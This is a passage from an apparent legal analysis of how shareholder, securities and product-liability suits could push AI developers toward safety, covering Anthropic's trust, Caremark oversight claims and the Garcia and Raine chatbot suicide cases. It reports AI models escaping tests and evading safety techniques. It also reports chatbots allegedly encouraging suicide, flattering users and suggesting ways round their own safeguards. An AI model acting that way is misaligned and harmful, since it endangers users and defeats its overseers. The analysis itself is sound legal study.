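Listing therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 5,000. Before listing, hardly anyone except founders and the largest investors could sue, and they would often have the most to lose from a delayed release. Afterwards, a foundation or a few dozen well-paid employees might qualify. The $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million, so the threshold is the same whether the developer is worth $500 billion or $2 trillion.

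This could soon matter. In May 2026 OpenAI hoped to go public that fall, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026), and Anthropic filed to go public in October. In a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, the plaintiff must generally have owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so a critic generally can't buy shares after a bad decision in order to challenge it.

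Winning such a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. If safety staff asked for a six-week delay and the board released the model anyway, the directors would still have met their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning stock in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A board that read the staff's report and recorded its reasons would almost certainly win. It would be more vulnerable if it never saw the report, which may at least give directors a reason to ask for evidence about safety.

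An investor could also use the balancing duty against caution, by complaining that the board had delayed a profitable model for too long, since shareholders' returns are one of the three things the directors must weigh. But the same lenient test would protect the board. This corporate form's main safety benefit is that it lets careful directors give up some profit without much fear of their shareholders, but it does very little to force careless directors to act.

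OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by barring directors from considering profit at all when they make decisions about safety. A shareholder who sued over that clause could argue that she was enforcing the prohibition rather than the balancing duty, so section 367's minimum shareholding requirement shouldn't apply to her. That argument is reasonable given the statute's wording, but it is untested.

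### Who could enforce Anthropic's trust

Anthropic added a separate safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of the company's board. Like the directors of a charity, the trustees have a stated purpose to pursue, but the trust has no ordinary beneficiaries who could sue them for neglecting it.

If Anthropic refused to seat directors the trustees had chosen, the trustees could sue, because the trust holds a special class of shares that carries the right to elect them. A dispute over the trustees' own failures would be more difficult. Suppose they kept reappointing directors who ignored serious warnings about a model. Under the terms the trust's designers described in 2023, the company itself could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of shareholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough. But the directors under criticism would make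 up most of the company's board, and many shareholders might be happy with how fast they were moving.

An outside group that thought the trustees had abandoned safety would have no obvious way to sue. It could ask Delaware's attorney general to intervene, arguing that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable. Jennings used that kind of authority over OpenAI, but OpenAI's nonprofit was undoubtedly a charity with valuable assets, while Anthropic's trust mainly holds voting rights in a business. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, which might leave even a sympathetic attorney general with little to enforce.

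## Shareholder and securities suits

Shareholders who don't care about a developer's public-benefit mission can still sue over unsafe AI if it costs them money. In a derivative suit, a shareholder accuses the directors of breaching their duty to the company, and any money recovered goes to the company. In a securities suit, investors accuse the company or its executives of misleading them, and the investors receive any money recovered.

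### Directors who fail to oversee

Courts rarely hold directors liable for bad business decisions, but Delaware courts can hold them liable for failing to oversee the business. The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), about a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The plaintiff must show that the directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for bringing serious problems to the board, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both amount to bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for two decades plaintiffs mostly lost.

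*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived the claim. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen test results showing contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report such results, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. The directors later settled for $60 million.

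In 2021 a Delaware judge applied *Marchand* to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and according to the complaint the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns. The payment was about 1% of the more than $20 billion that grounding the plane cost Boeing, so the changes to the board may have mattered more than the money.

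### What a plaintiff would have to show about model safety

A plaintiff could easily argue that model safety is mission critical for a frontier developer, since the developers say so themselves. Proving bad faith would be harder. OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt releases, so a plaintiff probably couldn't claim that it had no system of oversight. She would need board papers showing that the directors learned of a specific danger, such as agents escaping from their tests, and knowingly did nothing. OpenAI paused training after an escape in August 2026, and that kind of response would defeat such a claim.

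A shareholder who sues directors for failing to oversee the company may also need to show that the company broke the law. Delaware judges have mostly limited oversight claims to legal violations rather than business risks. In 2022, one dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because nobody had shown that the directors let the company break the law. An AI developer's directors could raise the same defense after an AI disaster. Statutes that require developers to publish and follow a safety plan, like the one California passed in 2025, would weaken that defense.

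Finally, the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can take over the claim only if at least half the directors couldn't judge it impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves.

Two frontier developers have settled derivative suits on subjects other than AI safety. Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance and to create a board committee for it, after shareholders sued over its antitrust violations. Meta's current and former directors and officers agreed to a $190 million settlement over user privacy. In both cases shareholders could point to specific legal duties. The Alphabet settlement is probably the better model for AI safety, because it changed what the board has to oversee.

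### When a safety promise becomes securities fraud

Most securities suits rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Investors have to prove all of the following:

1. The company or an executive made a false statement, or left out a fact that made a statement misleading.
2. The statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important.
3. The speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about that.
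4. The deception was connected to buying or selling the company's securities.
5. Investors relied on it. For a widely traded stock, courts presume this, because the market price reflects public statements.
6. Investors lost money, and the deception caused the loss.

Claims based on vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" usually fail at the first or second step. Opinions are also hard to challenge unless the speaker didn't hold them or concealed facts that undercut them.

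Congress added a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995. A company isn't liable for a prediction if it labels the statement as a prediction and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. "We plan to test every model" is therefore much safer to say than "we tested this model". The same law freezes discovery until the judge rules on the motion to dismiss, so investors have to build their complaint from leaks, former employees and documents made public in other lawsuits.

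Suppose a listed developer says that outside experts tested its newest model, although its executives know that nobody did. Criminals then use the model to break into several banks, reporters discover that the tests never happened, and the shares fall from $100 to $80. Other AI stocks fall 5% the same day, which accounts for $5 of the drop. An economist attributes $10 of the remaining $15 to the attack and $5 to the discovery of the lie. The company would argue that investors can recover only the $5 caused by the discovery. Investors would claim the full $15, because the lie had concealed the risk of such an attack. If they had bought 500 million shares at the inflated price, the two sides would be disputing whether they had lost $2.5 billion or $7.5 billion.

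A warning can also mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. Alphabet had found a software flaw that exposed data from its Google+ social network, but it kept telling investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let investors' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle. In May 2026 the Second Circuit was less receptive to investors in Gap, the clothing company. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) explains that the judges rejected a rule that failing to disclose that a risk has already occurred is always misleading. They distinguished specific events from risks that are common throughout an industry, like unsold clothes. A model's escape looks much more like a specific event, though developers might argue that misbehaving models are now common throughout their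 industry.

The closest precedent for a suit over safety promises is again about Boeing. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, investors led by Rhode Island's treasurer alleged that the company had misled them about putting safety first. A trial judge allowed a class action, but the Fourth Circuit reversed her order in July 2026. According to Cornerstone Research, the investors' expert had listed several ways to measure how much the statements had inflated the share price without committing to one. Investors suing an AI developer would also have to commit to a method, and measuring the inflation may be harder because a developer's share price moves for so many reasons.

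### The record so far

The earliest AI cases concerned "AI-washing", which Insurance Journal (2025) describes as exaggerating or falsifying a company's AI capabilities. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. In 2025 it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human contractors actually made. These cases punish companies for claiming to have more AI than they do, so they hardly affect frontier developers.

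Private suits have had mixed results. Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, agreed to pay investors $15 million over claims about what its scanners could detect. In 2024 a California judge dismissed a suit alleging that Tesla had overstated the safety of its self-driving software, partly because some of the statements were about the future. More recent suits concern spending and construction. In January 2026 investors sued CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, over delays at its data centers, and Oracle's bondholders sued the company over how much more it would borrow for AI.

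Cornerstone Research, which works with Stanford Law School, counted 121 new securities class actions in federal and state courts in the first half of 2026, up from 93 in the previous six months. Fifteen of them were related to AI, including seven about AI development and five about data centers. There were 16 AI-related suits in all of 2025 and seven in 2023. The consulting firm NERA counted 118 federal suits. At that rate the year would end with about 236, slightly above the 2023 record of 233, according to Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026).

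The AI suits were also unusually large. The defendants lost $385 billion of market value when the alleged truth came out, 73% of the total for all the suits. This figure includes losses unrelated to fraud, so it isn't an estimate of damages, and a few giant companies can account for most of it. On a broader measure, which starts from each company's highest share price, two AI suits made up two thirds of the total.

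Cornerstone Research lists three securities class actions that reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, none of which concerned AI. That makes 2026 the first year since 2009 with more than one trial. The defendants won two of the cases. In the third, jurors found Elon Musk liable for misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Fraud law already protected investors in private developers, but without a public market price, each investor would have to prove reliance separately, which makes a class action nearly impossible. Google's parent and Meta have been public for years. SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies as xAI's owner, went public in June 2026. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential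 SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted confidential listing documents in June, but on November 20 Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026) still described its listing as only a possibility.

A listing also exposes a company to claims under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes it liable for material errors, even honest ones, in the registration statement it files to sell shares. The statutory safe harbor doesn't apply to an initial public offering, but judges can protect predictions that carry specific warnings under a similar, older doctrine. Damages can't exceed the offering price, so Anthropic's theoretical maximum is the roughly $93.5 billion its public offering raised. An investor who bought at $97 and sold at $88 would have no Section 11 damages, because the price never fell below $83.

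Section 11 plaintiffs must also trace their shares to the faulty registration statement. This is easy while every share on the market comes from the offering, but very hard once other shares are mixed in. Anthropic sold another 313 million unregistered shares to business partners including Google and Nvidia. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such shares generally become ordinary Class A stock when their holders sell them to outsiders. Once these or employees' older shares reach the market, most later buyers will be unable to prove that theirs came from the offering.

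*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing has about 94 pages of risk factors. In them, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of misaligned models undermining its own safety research. It also says that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If Anthropic already knew that this ability had declined, investors could challenge the word "may" as misleading, much as Alphabet's investors challenged its risk factors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing plays down the danger. But a mild tone isn't fraud, so investors would need to identify a specific fact that the company knew and left out.

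These warnings mostly protect Anthropic from its investors, who can't easily claim they weren't told about the risks. But the warnings could help other plaintiffs. A company that has published dozens of pages about dangerous models would struggle to convince a jury in an injury case that it didn't foresee the danger, or a Delaware judge that safety wasn't mission critical.

Listed companies must also describe their major lawsuits and set money aside when they expect a loss they can estimate. An injury or copyright suit against Anthropic can therefore appear in its quarterly reports, and analysts will ask about it. According to Nolan, Anthropic already warns in the filing that its court fight with the Pentagon, which has labeled the company a supply-chain risk, could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends.

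### Founder control, records and arbitration

Anthropic's founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Public shareholders therefore can't vote out a board that neglects safety, so lawsuits matter more to them. The trust may also make derivative suits harder to bring. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a judge may consider the directors they choose more independent than a founder's friends.

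Delaware made shareholder suits harder in March 2025 by protecting some deals with controlling shareholders and limiting requests for company records. The second change matters more for safety oversight. Before suing, a shareholder with good reason to suspect wrongdoing can demand company records, which is how the Boeing plaintiffs got more than 44,000 documents. The amendments generally limit these demands to formal records such as board minutes and the papers directors received. Those records would still show that a board never discussed safety, as at Blue Bell. They are less likely to show what directors privately thought of a warning, which is evidence plaintiffs need to prove that the directors consciously ignored it.

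Delaware sets no minimum holding for an ordinary oversight suit (the minimum in section 367 covers only claims about a public benefit corporation's balancing duty). Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets companies require plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of the shares. SpaceX adopted the full 3%, worth roughly $37 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation used in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* put the stake at about $53 billion, based on a later share price. Hardly anyone but Musk could meet that threshold alone.

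SpaceX has also tried to eliminate class actions. The SEC used to block listings by companies that forced investors into arbitration, but it stopped in September 2025, according to Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before*. SpaceX's bylaws send most disputes to a Texas business court and, if that court can't hear them, to arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). In either place shareholders have to sue one by one, and someone who lost $2,000 won't pay an expert to calculate how much a false safety claim inflated the share price.

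Pension funds could afford to. The Texas Lawbook reports that New York's state and city comptrollers and California's public employees' fund objected to SpaceX's terms in May 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect court challenges and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Anthropic would find it hard to copy these terms because another 2025 Delaware amendment appears to guarantee that shareholders can bring such claims in at least one court in the state.

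### When shareholders gain from the risk

Even without these obstacles, shareholders would sue only over harm that lowers the share price. Suppose skipping a safety test earns a developer $2 billion and exposes the public to $10 billion of expected harm. Courts would make the company pay $1 billion of that. Shareholders would gain $1 billion, and the public would be left with an expected loss of $9 billion. Shareholders would have no financial reason to sue over the decision unless the company lied about it.

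Securities law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that never claims to test its models can't mislead investors about testing, and one that warns broadly of possible disasters is hard to sue if one happens. Investors might even sue a cautious company, claiming it hid how much its safety pauses would cost. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to check whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Some investors may want them to keep it because they fear a disaster, but others will put revenue first.

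Large index funds are a possible exception, since they own shares in nearly every company and would lose money if one developer damaged the rest of the economy. A shareholder sued Meta on similar grounds, arguing that its directors should consider the harm its products do to diversified investors' other holdings. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company alone.

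## Wrongful-death and product-liability suits

People who blame a chatbot for an injury, and families who blame one for a death, sue under established product-liability and negligence law. As of early December 2026, no jury had decided such a case against an AI developer. The plaintiffs' claims about the chatbots therefore remain allegations, even in cases that a judge has allowed to proceed.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

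The main claim is usually that the product's design was defective. California, where most of the suits are, lets a plaintiff prove this in two ways. One is the consumer-expectation test, which requires showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Few jurors would expect a chatbot to help a child plan his suicide. But California courts reserve this test for products that people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that people have no settled expectations about how a language model behaves over months of conversation.

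Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors consider how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. The Raines have a good argument that a safer design was feasible. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

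Blocking has drawbacks too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. A filter that ended 90% of those conversations and wrongly cut off 1% of all other users would stop about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake. A jury might consider those mistakes acceptable if the filter prevented deaths, though some suicidal people could be worse off if the chatbot suddenly stopped answering.

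In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or could have known of a danger and that a warning would have prevented the injury. Garcia said she would have kept her son off Character.AI if warned. The defendants objected that she hadn't described any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his technology, but the judge knew of no rule requiring her to. The law professor Eric Goldman asks in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* whether a parent who didn't use the app would have seen a warning.

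In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless, but doesn't have to show that a chatbot is a product. A wrongful-death claim depends on an underlying claim, such as negligence or product liability. It lets close relatives recover for their own losses, such as the financial support and companionship the dead person provided. Families usually add a survival action, which covers what the dead person could have sued for.

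### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He came to feel he was in love with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist treated him for anxiety without knowing about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and killed himself moments after the character urged him to "come home".

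In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed the allegations were true. She dismissed the claim that the companies intentionally inflicted emotional distress but kept the claims for product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, among others. She also gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

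Of Conway's rulings, the one on Google exposes frontier developers to the most risk. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway held that a company supplying a defective component can be liable for harm done by the finished product, and Garcia had alleged that Google built the underlying model and supplied computing services the app needed to run. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, finding it plausible that Google had known of the danger. Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021 because of safety concerns, and its employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to the text.

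Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for the resulting products. The decision is somewhat narrower, because Conway wrote that using technology similar to what Google had made public wouldn't be enough for liability. Goldman also points out that Conway couldn't yet consider what either company had done about the employees' warnings.

The evidence never came out in court. In January 2026 the parties reported "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The companies disclosed no terms. ABC 17 News reports that about a week later Character.AI and the families' lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center said they would keep working together on youth safety. Their statement created no enforceable obligations.

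### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26, 2025, four months after the death of their son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

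*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* (October 2025) includes strict liability and negligence claims, each covering both design and warnings. Its defendants include unnamed employees and investors. In this version, Adam Raine's parents added the allegation that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on suicide in the year before he died. If they can prove that OpenAI did so knowing the danger, they would have a much stronger case for punitive damages.

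OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how to do that. In California, misuse defeats a claim completely only if the company couldn't have foreseen it, and any company with millions of teenage users should expect some of them to get around a filter. Foreseeable misuse may still reduce the damages by the user's share of the blame.

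No judge has ruled on the merits. The suit is now part of coordinated proceeding No. 5431 under the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026). No trial date had been announced by early December.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law developed around physical objects, and courts usually hold that the ideas and words inside them aren't products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to let them sue the publisher for product liability.

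Conway separated the app from its content. Garcia could sue over the app's lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, users' inability to exclude indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". Conway drew on a Florida case in which a judge treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit alleging that it had distracted a driver. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after her ruling. That is right only in the sense that she never ruled on evidence.

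Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He has a point about mannerisms such as stuttering, which exist only in the text. A missing age check is much easier to separate from the content. He also argued that the Constitution prevents courts from requiring age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

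The nearest California precedent favors the developers on product liability. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims against Meta and other companies. But she let the negligence claim proceed against all of them, as *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts, and Meta and YouTube lost on negligence at trial in March 2026. If the ChatGPT plaintiffs lost their product liability claims, they could no longer make OpenAI prove that its design was worth the risk, but they could still take a negligence claim to a jury.

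### Does Section 230 cover a model's own text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why Facebook usually isn't liable for a user's post. The law doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, and a chatbot's reply has no obvious author other than the company behind the chatbot. The law's two sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court argument in 2023.

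Developers can respond that a model follows a user's instructions and recombines text other people wrote. Character.AI could add that users write the descriptions of many of its characters. But according to Garcia's complaint, even those characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

The main defenses that Conway described did not include Section 230. The companies relied instead on their users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Goldman observes that this let them avoid taking a position on whether they had published those words. Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 because their users write the posts, but even they have struggled. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge again rejected the defense in November 2025 and sent three cases to bellwether trials. Chatbot developers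 seem less likely to succeed with it, though no ruling in the injury suits appears to have settled whether Section 230 protects them.

### Is the output protected speech?

Conway let the companies assert their users' First Amendment rights, as a beer seller can challenge a law on its customers' behalf. However, she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She reasoned that speech has to express something, and that the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model do so. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in a 2024 opinion whether a platform that leaves its decisions to AI is still making an expressive choice.

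Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who is speaking. He cites an Illinois ruling that rejected addiction claims over the game platform Roblox, partly because engaging speech is still protected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. AEI, a think tank, warns that companies would develop fewer generative AI tools if other courts followed Conway.

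The critics are probably right that chatbot text is speech of some kind, but the companies could still lose. Unlike a book or film, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot's replies go to one person, sometimes after months of messages about that person's despair. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and telephone to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defense. The developers can answer that Carter knew exactly what she was encouraging.

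### Does a suicide or a crime break the chain?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ended everyone else's responsibility. The main exceptions were for those who had custody of the victim, such as hospitals, and those whose wrongdoing had caused the victim's mental disturbance. In 1988 California's supreme court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to send him to a psychiatrist. That ruling helps OpenAI against a claim that ChatGPT merely failed to prevent a suicide, but much less against a claim that it encouraged one.

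Conway held that the defendants owed a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control, though she rejected the idea that Character.AI had anything like custody of Sewell.

The plaintiffs must still prove that the person would otherwise have lived. More than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, and some of them would die by suicide whatever it replied, so such a conversation does not prove causation by itself. Complete, timestamped chat logs are far better evidence than most injury plaintiffs have. The person's history also matters. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, as having had no mental health problems, and adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. If that is correct, his family could prove causation more easily than the Raines.

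When a user harms someone else, the victim's lawyers have to show that the company could have foreseen the crime. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. That argument would be harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because the plaintiffs say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). California therapists have had a duty since 1976 to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. The victims' families want a similar duty for AI companies, although a therapist knows a few dozen patients and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

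### The other suits

Proceeding No. 5431 began with 12 cases involving suicides and mental breakdowns. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm. They blame features such as its memory of intimate details, its flattery and its imitation of empathy.

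In one of the 12 suits, the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, alleges that ChatGPT fed her son's paranoia about her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). A separate federal suit covers the same deaths. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to defer to the state case, but he refused in April 2026, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Hagens Berman. He didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in both courts, which could reach different conclusions.

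Habib's suit was one of four injury suits filed on October 14, 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law says the chatbot led Habib, unprompted, into discussions that convinced him life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are recovering. Bernard and Hendrix report that the lawyers expect the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

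In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Google told Axios that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times. If so, a jury may have to decide whether referring a user to a hotline is enough when the chatbot keeps discussing the plan.

Suits over medical advice are multiplying. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose accuse ChatGPT of acting as his "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says he delayed care because of ChatGPT's advice and then had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family alleges ChatGPT designed a schedule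 for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. OpenAI can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which held that a publisher was not liable for errors in a mushroom guidebook, but a schedule made for one patient is more like a doctor's advice than a page in a guidebook.

At least one plaintiff has won a court order against OpenAI. In April 2026, a woman who said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off it. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The logs were more useful than the lock, because OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued.

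### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their products since the first suits. The last column is a judgment based on the timing and on what else was happening.

| Date | Change | What came before | Credit to the suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter safeguards for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Garcia's suit, the same week | Large |
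| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | A second suit, in Texas, a few days earlier | Large |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines' suit and heavy press coverage, 34 days earlier | Large |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI finishes ending open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits, a federal inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill | Shared |
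| January 2026 | OpenAI begins using age prediction to identify likely minors on ChatGPT | A Senate hearing with Garcia and Matthew Raine in September, and a California law in force from January 1 | Shared |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | An earlier removal, in August 2025, before the Raines sued | Small |
| February 2026 | OpenAI promises to refer more dangerous users to police | The Tumbler Ridge shooting and pressure from Canada's government | None |

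The argument that the suits changed a company's behavior is strongest where the company responded within days. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. But the *New York Times* reported Adam's story the same day, and the family's evidence was central to both the article and the complaint, so nobody can separate the effect of the suit from that of the publicity. OpenAI may also have already been working on some of the safeguards.

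Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is the biggest change, and it came a year after Garcia sued. The company's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, both of which the suits had helped to produce. Conway's refusal to dismiss Garcia's case had also increased the financial risk of keeping teenagers on the app, so the suits probably deserve a good part of the credit for the ban.

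It is less clear how much the lawsuits influenced OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, then brought it back for paying customers who missed it. When OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT, the company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The pending suits gave OpenAI another reason to retire the model, but it had already been trying to replace it. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised in February to change its policy, before an injured girl's family sued it in British Columbia in March and seven more suits followed in San Francisco in April.

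### Do these duties reach frontier training and release?

The ChatGPT plaintiffs are already challenging the decision to release a model, accusing OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's safety tests. A verdict for them would give every developer a reason to finish testing before a launch. But each plaintiff has to connect the missing tests to her own injury. Jurors would ask whether another month of testing would have revealed how GPT-4o talked to suicidal teenagers, but would have no reason to ask whether it could design a pathogen. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that the cases could lead to mandatory testing for specific harms before deployment. He conceded that this was narrower than some people want, but hoped it would break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated".

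The suits could also affect how developers train models, because flattery comes partly from training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If juries treated flattery as a design defect, developers would have to be more careful about which answers they reward. But that wouldn't give them a reason to train a less capable model or delay a more capable one. Unless a model escapes, this kind of suit can't begin until after its release, because a model kept inside the company has no customers to injure.

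As precedents for catastrophic misuse, the suits over shootings could matter more than those over suicides, because the shooting victims never used the product. If a court holds that OpenAI owed a duty to the children in Tumbler Ridge, people hurt in a cyberattack or a biological attack could make a similar argument against the developer whose model the attacker used. Much would depend on how the court defined the duty. If it covered only accounts that the company had already flagged, a developer could reduce its liability by monitoring its users less. If it also covered accounts that a reasonably careful company would have flagged, monitoring less wouldn't reduce liability, but developers would probably read more of their users' private conversations.

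## Consumer protection suits by states and regulators

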